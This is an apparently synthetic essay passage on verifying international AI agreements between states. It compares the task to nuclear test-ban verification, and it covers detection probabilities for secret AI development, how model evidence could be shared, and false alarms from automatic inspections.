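Under the test ban, the IDC supplies data and analysis, and the states judge what the evidence shows. AI verification proposals mostly keep this division. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) describe verification between states as a way for the parties themselves to determine whether what they observe fits their agreement. Harack and colleagues define it similarly.

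The arrangement makes sense because test results can't determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban.

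A fairly low chance of detection may deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that considers secretly advancing its AI during an agreement. Under the paper's assumptions, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%. Monitoring at that level would take about 31 months on average to find a violation, which implies that the cheater needs about a year to succeed. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require finding violations about six times as fast, in roughly five months on average. The cost of faster monitoring could keep countries from joining.

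Leaving the judgement to states would work less well for AI in one respect, because the raw evidence would be harder to share. Every signatory of the test ban can receive and analyse the raw xenon data, but the raw evidence about a model might include its weights and a set of hazardous questions, which no inspectorate could safely send to nearly 200 governments. Most governments would have to rely on a summary from the inspectorate or from the few countries with enough expertise. Jointly inspected code, as in the OpenMined demonstration, might let more of them confirm a result without seeing the weights or questions.

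Ambiguous results would also need an agreed next step. When the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot resolve a discrepancy at a nuclear facility, it often has the material recounted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites this as a slow and costly precedent. The procedure under the test ban treaty is also unsettled. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asks what part the treaty's Executive Council should play when states question each other's compliance, and argues that building confidence in private is easier than resolving concerns in public.

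Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some inspections to start automatically, because states have been reluctant to demand them when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. This would remove a political obstacle, but false alarms would do more harm. If a flag from the single test in the example triggered an inspection, about 11 in 12 inspections would be of developers that had complied. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the flag first would reduce that share to slightly more than half.
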